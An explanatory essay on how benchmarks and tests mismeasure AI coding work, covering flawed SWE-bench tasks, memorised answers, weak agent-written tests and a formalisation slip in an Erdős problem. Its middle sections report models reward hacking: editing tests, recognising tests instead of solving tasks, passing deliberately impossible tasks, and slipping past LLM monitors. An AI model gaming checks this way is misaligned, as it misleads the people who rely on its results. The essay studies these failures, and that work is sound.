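Scores on SWE-bench Verified have kept rising. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have so little room left to improve.

Results differ on benchmarks that also try to judge quality. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7% on its Senior SWE-Bench. Each model succeeded on 33 tasks, but all three succeeded on only 13, and at least one succeeded on 55. Someone who could reliably recognise the best of the three solutions would therefore get an acceptable one for about 58% of the tasks. A month earlier, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presented 150 tasks prepared by more than 20 open-source maintainers, with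 criteria for what would stop them merging a change. It concluded that the best models still struggled.

Neither result repeats METR's study. The tasks are different and probably harder, so the gap between 97% and 34.7% doesn't measure how much the tests miss. Both companies also sell products to people who build or use coding models, and Cognition makes a coding agent. Still, the results suggest that the problem METR found persists in newer models.

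*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 AI-written changes after projects had merged them and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the AI-written ones would. In 69.6% of cases, the coding agent that wrote the change also made the fix. Almost nothing visible at the time of merging indicated whether a change would need fixing.

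A maintainer's decision to merge a change is also a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Most came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the change worked.

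Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 pieces of test code by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak explicit checks or none. A test without a check runs the code and passes unless the code crashes. If engineers trained a model by rewarding it for passing its own tests, it could raise its reward by writing weaker ones.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests also reject code that follows the instructions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such cases. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed.

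OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave a much higher figure. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution failed if it used another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked work that the description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once and the description mentioned only the third.

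About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could pass them without knowing the hidden details, a flawless programmer who followed the descriptions would score at most about 84%, and Claude Opus 5's 97% would include at least 67 passes on problems that such a programmer should fail. Some of these problems are probably very hard rather than impossible, and a model may guess the name a typical programmer would use. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each recite parts of some problems or their official solutions, which are public and were evidently in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included, from memory, the release in which the unmentioned detail had appeared. A model can score above a perfect worker by reproducing the peculiarities of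 the answer key, as with the wrong labels in ImageNet.

This also affects METR's comparison, because METR assumed that any change that failed the tests was bad. In a small check of 27 problems, maintainers found a valid change among the failures for only one. That result is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI picked out the problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated, and a flawed test can still reject bad changes. If METR's assumption is somewhat wrong, the true merge rates are a little higher than it reported.

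OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers found tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, and tests too thin to catch an incomplete solution. They judged thin tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the AI agents put that figure at 4.1%.

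OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. When it dropped SWE-bench Verified, the news site The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI gave examples that anyone can look up, and in its second audit it found fault with a benchmark it had promoted.

OpenAI's explanation is that programmers write tests to confirm a particular change, not to define what any correct change must do. The people involved have usually discussed the change beforehand and know what the tests leave out. Without that discussion, tests used as a loss function reject some correct changes and accept some incorrect ones.

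### Passing without doing the work

The maintainers' complaints mostly concerned honest attempts that fell short. Reward hacking, by contrast, means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend and would not accept, such as altering the tests or finding the stored answer.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports many cases of reward hacking in tests of programming and AI research. OpenAI's o3 did it in 0.7% of attempts on one set of tasks, and over 43 times as often on another, which implies about 30%. The model could see the whole scoring program in the second set, but those tasks were also harder. On one task, METR found reward hacking in every attempt. The rates for the two sets are probably underestimates, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

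The model seemed to understand the task. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of these plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a research institute that warns of extreme risks from AI, reprints METR's results for one task. o3 cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. There were 20 attempts with each wording, so the increase from 16 to 19 may be chance, but there was clearly no large improvement. People paid to do the same tasks, with a bonus for high scores, almost never did anything similar. METR knows of one case, but notes that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

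The models received no reward during METR's tests, so they must have learned the habit earlier. METR attributes it to training on automatically scored tasks, which had rewarded it. As with the prime-number function, a program that recognises the tests and a program that solves the problem are both optimal, and training will favour whichever the model finds first. On a hard problem, that may well be the program that recognises the tests.

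A high score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show whether a model has solved the problem or only found a way to pass the tests. To distinguish the two, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming exercises, and changed the tests so that no solution matching the written description could pass. In one version they changed a single expected result, so that a test might treat 7 as not prime. In the other they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that looked wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the model had broken its instructions.

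GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter exercises with one altered result. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, some of which complied with the ban on editing tests.

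A model that perfectly maximised the number of tests passed would score 100% on ImpossibleBench. These rates therefore show how far the models were from the optimum of their test reward, and in this case a larger distance is better. The rates don't measure how often models cheat on problems that they could solve honestly.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the shorter exercises with contradictory tests when the instructions were worded more loosely, and on 1% with the strict wording. The wording made no significant difference to its results on the normal exercises. The loosest wording told models to follow the description and pass all the tests, so it is debatable whether a model that followed the instruction to pass the tests was cheating. On the SWE-bench problems, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even with the strict wording, but an option to stop and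 ask for human help reduced that to 9%. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all the models, but they also solved fewer of the normal problems because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

Training against reward hacking is risky because engineers who use a second model to spot it and deduct points also reward any hacking that the second model misses. Zhong and colleagues found that language models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the shorter exercises, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench problems. METR would rather engineers fixed the scoring program each time someone finds a flaw in it.

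By June 2026, reward hacking was common enough to make a major measurement unreliable. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores the cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
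|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The first figure may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

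### Proofs and the statements they prove

Proof checkers for mathematics are much better verifiers than software tests. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof about all prime numbers must cover all of them, so handling four cases isn't enough. The checker accepts any valid proof, however odd, so it doesn't reject correct work for using the wrong name. It could still go wrong if its own code has a bug or someone slips an extra assumption into the proof, but the part that has to be trusted is small, and Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses.

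For the task "prove this formal statement", the gap between proxy and task is therefore almost zero, as it is in Go. An optimal prover would prove every formal statement that any person could. But mathematicians usually want the answer to a question in ordinary mathematical language, which someone has to translate into a formal statement. The checker can't compare the translation with the original question.

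Translations go wrong easily. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so "n − 1 is less than n" is false when n is 0. A mistake in the conditions can also make a statement trivially true. If a theorem is meant for numbers between 1 and 2 but is mistakenly written for numbers above 2 and below 1, no number meets both conditions, and a one-line proof is valid whatever the theorem claims.

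A subtler case arose in November 2025 over problem 124 in a catalogue of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with no power of the same base used twice. Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, produced a proof that Lean accepted, and early reports described it as solving a problem that had been open for nearly 30 years.

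The formal statement allowed the power 0, so every base could contribute a 1. The version that Erdős and three co-authors had published in 1996 did not, and it required the bases to have no common factor. With the 1s allowed, the problem is easy. List all the powers in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, and let a be the next number on the list at any point. For each base d, the next unlisted power, d^m, is at least a. The powers of d already listed therefore add up to

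1 + d + … + d^(m−1) = (d^m − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (a − 1)/(d − 1).

If we add this up over all the bases and use the condition on the fractions, we find that the numbers listed so far total at least a − 1. If they can already make every sum from 0 to their total, including a extends that range without a gap. The list starts with 1, so it can make every whole number.

Without the 1s, each base's total is smaller by 1 and the argument fails. The bases 3, 4 and 7 then cannot make 1, 2, 5 or 6, and it is hard to determine what happens for larger numbers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, said that Aristotle had solved a version of the problem but not the 1996 one. The easier wording seems to come from a later restatement by Erdős himself, so whoever wrote the formal statement may have copied it faithfully.

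People misunderstood what the theorem meant, though Lean and Aristotle had both worked correctly. They could find the error by reading a few lines instead of the whole proof. The problem's wording was also a clue, because it refers to every "large enough" number, and that phrase would have been unnecessary if the 1s were allowed, since there are then no exceptions.
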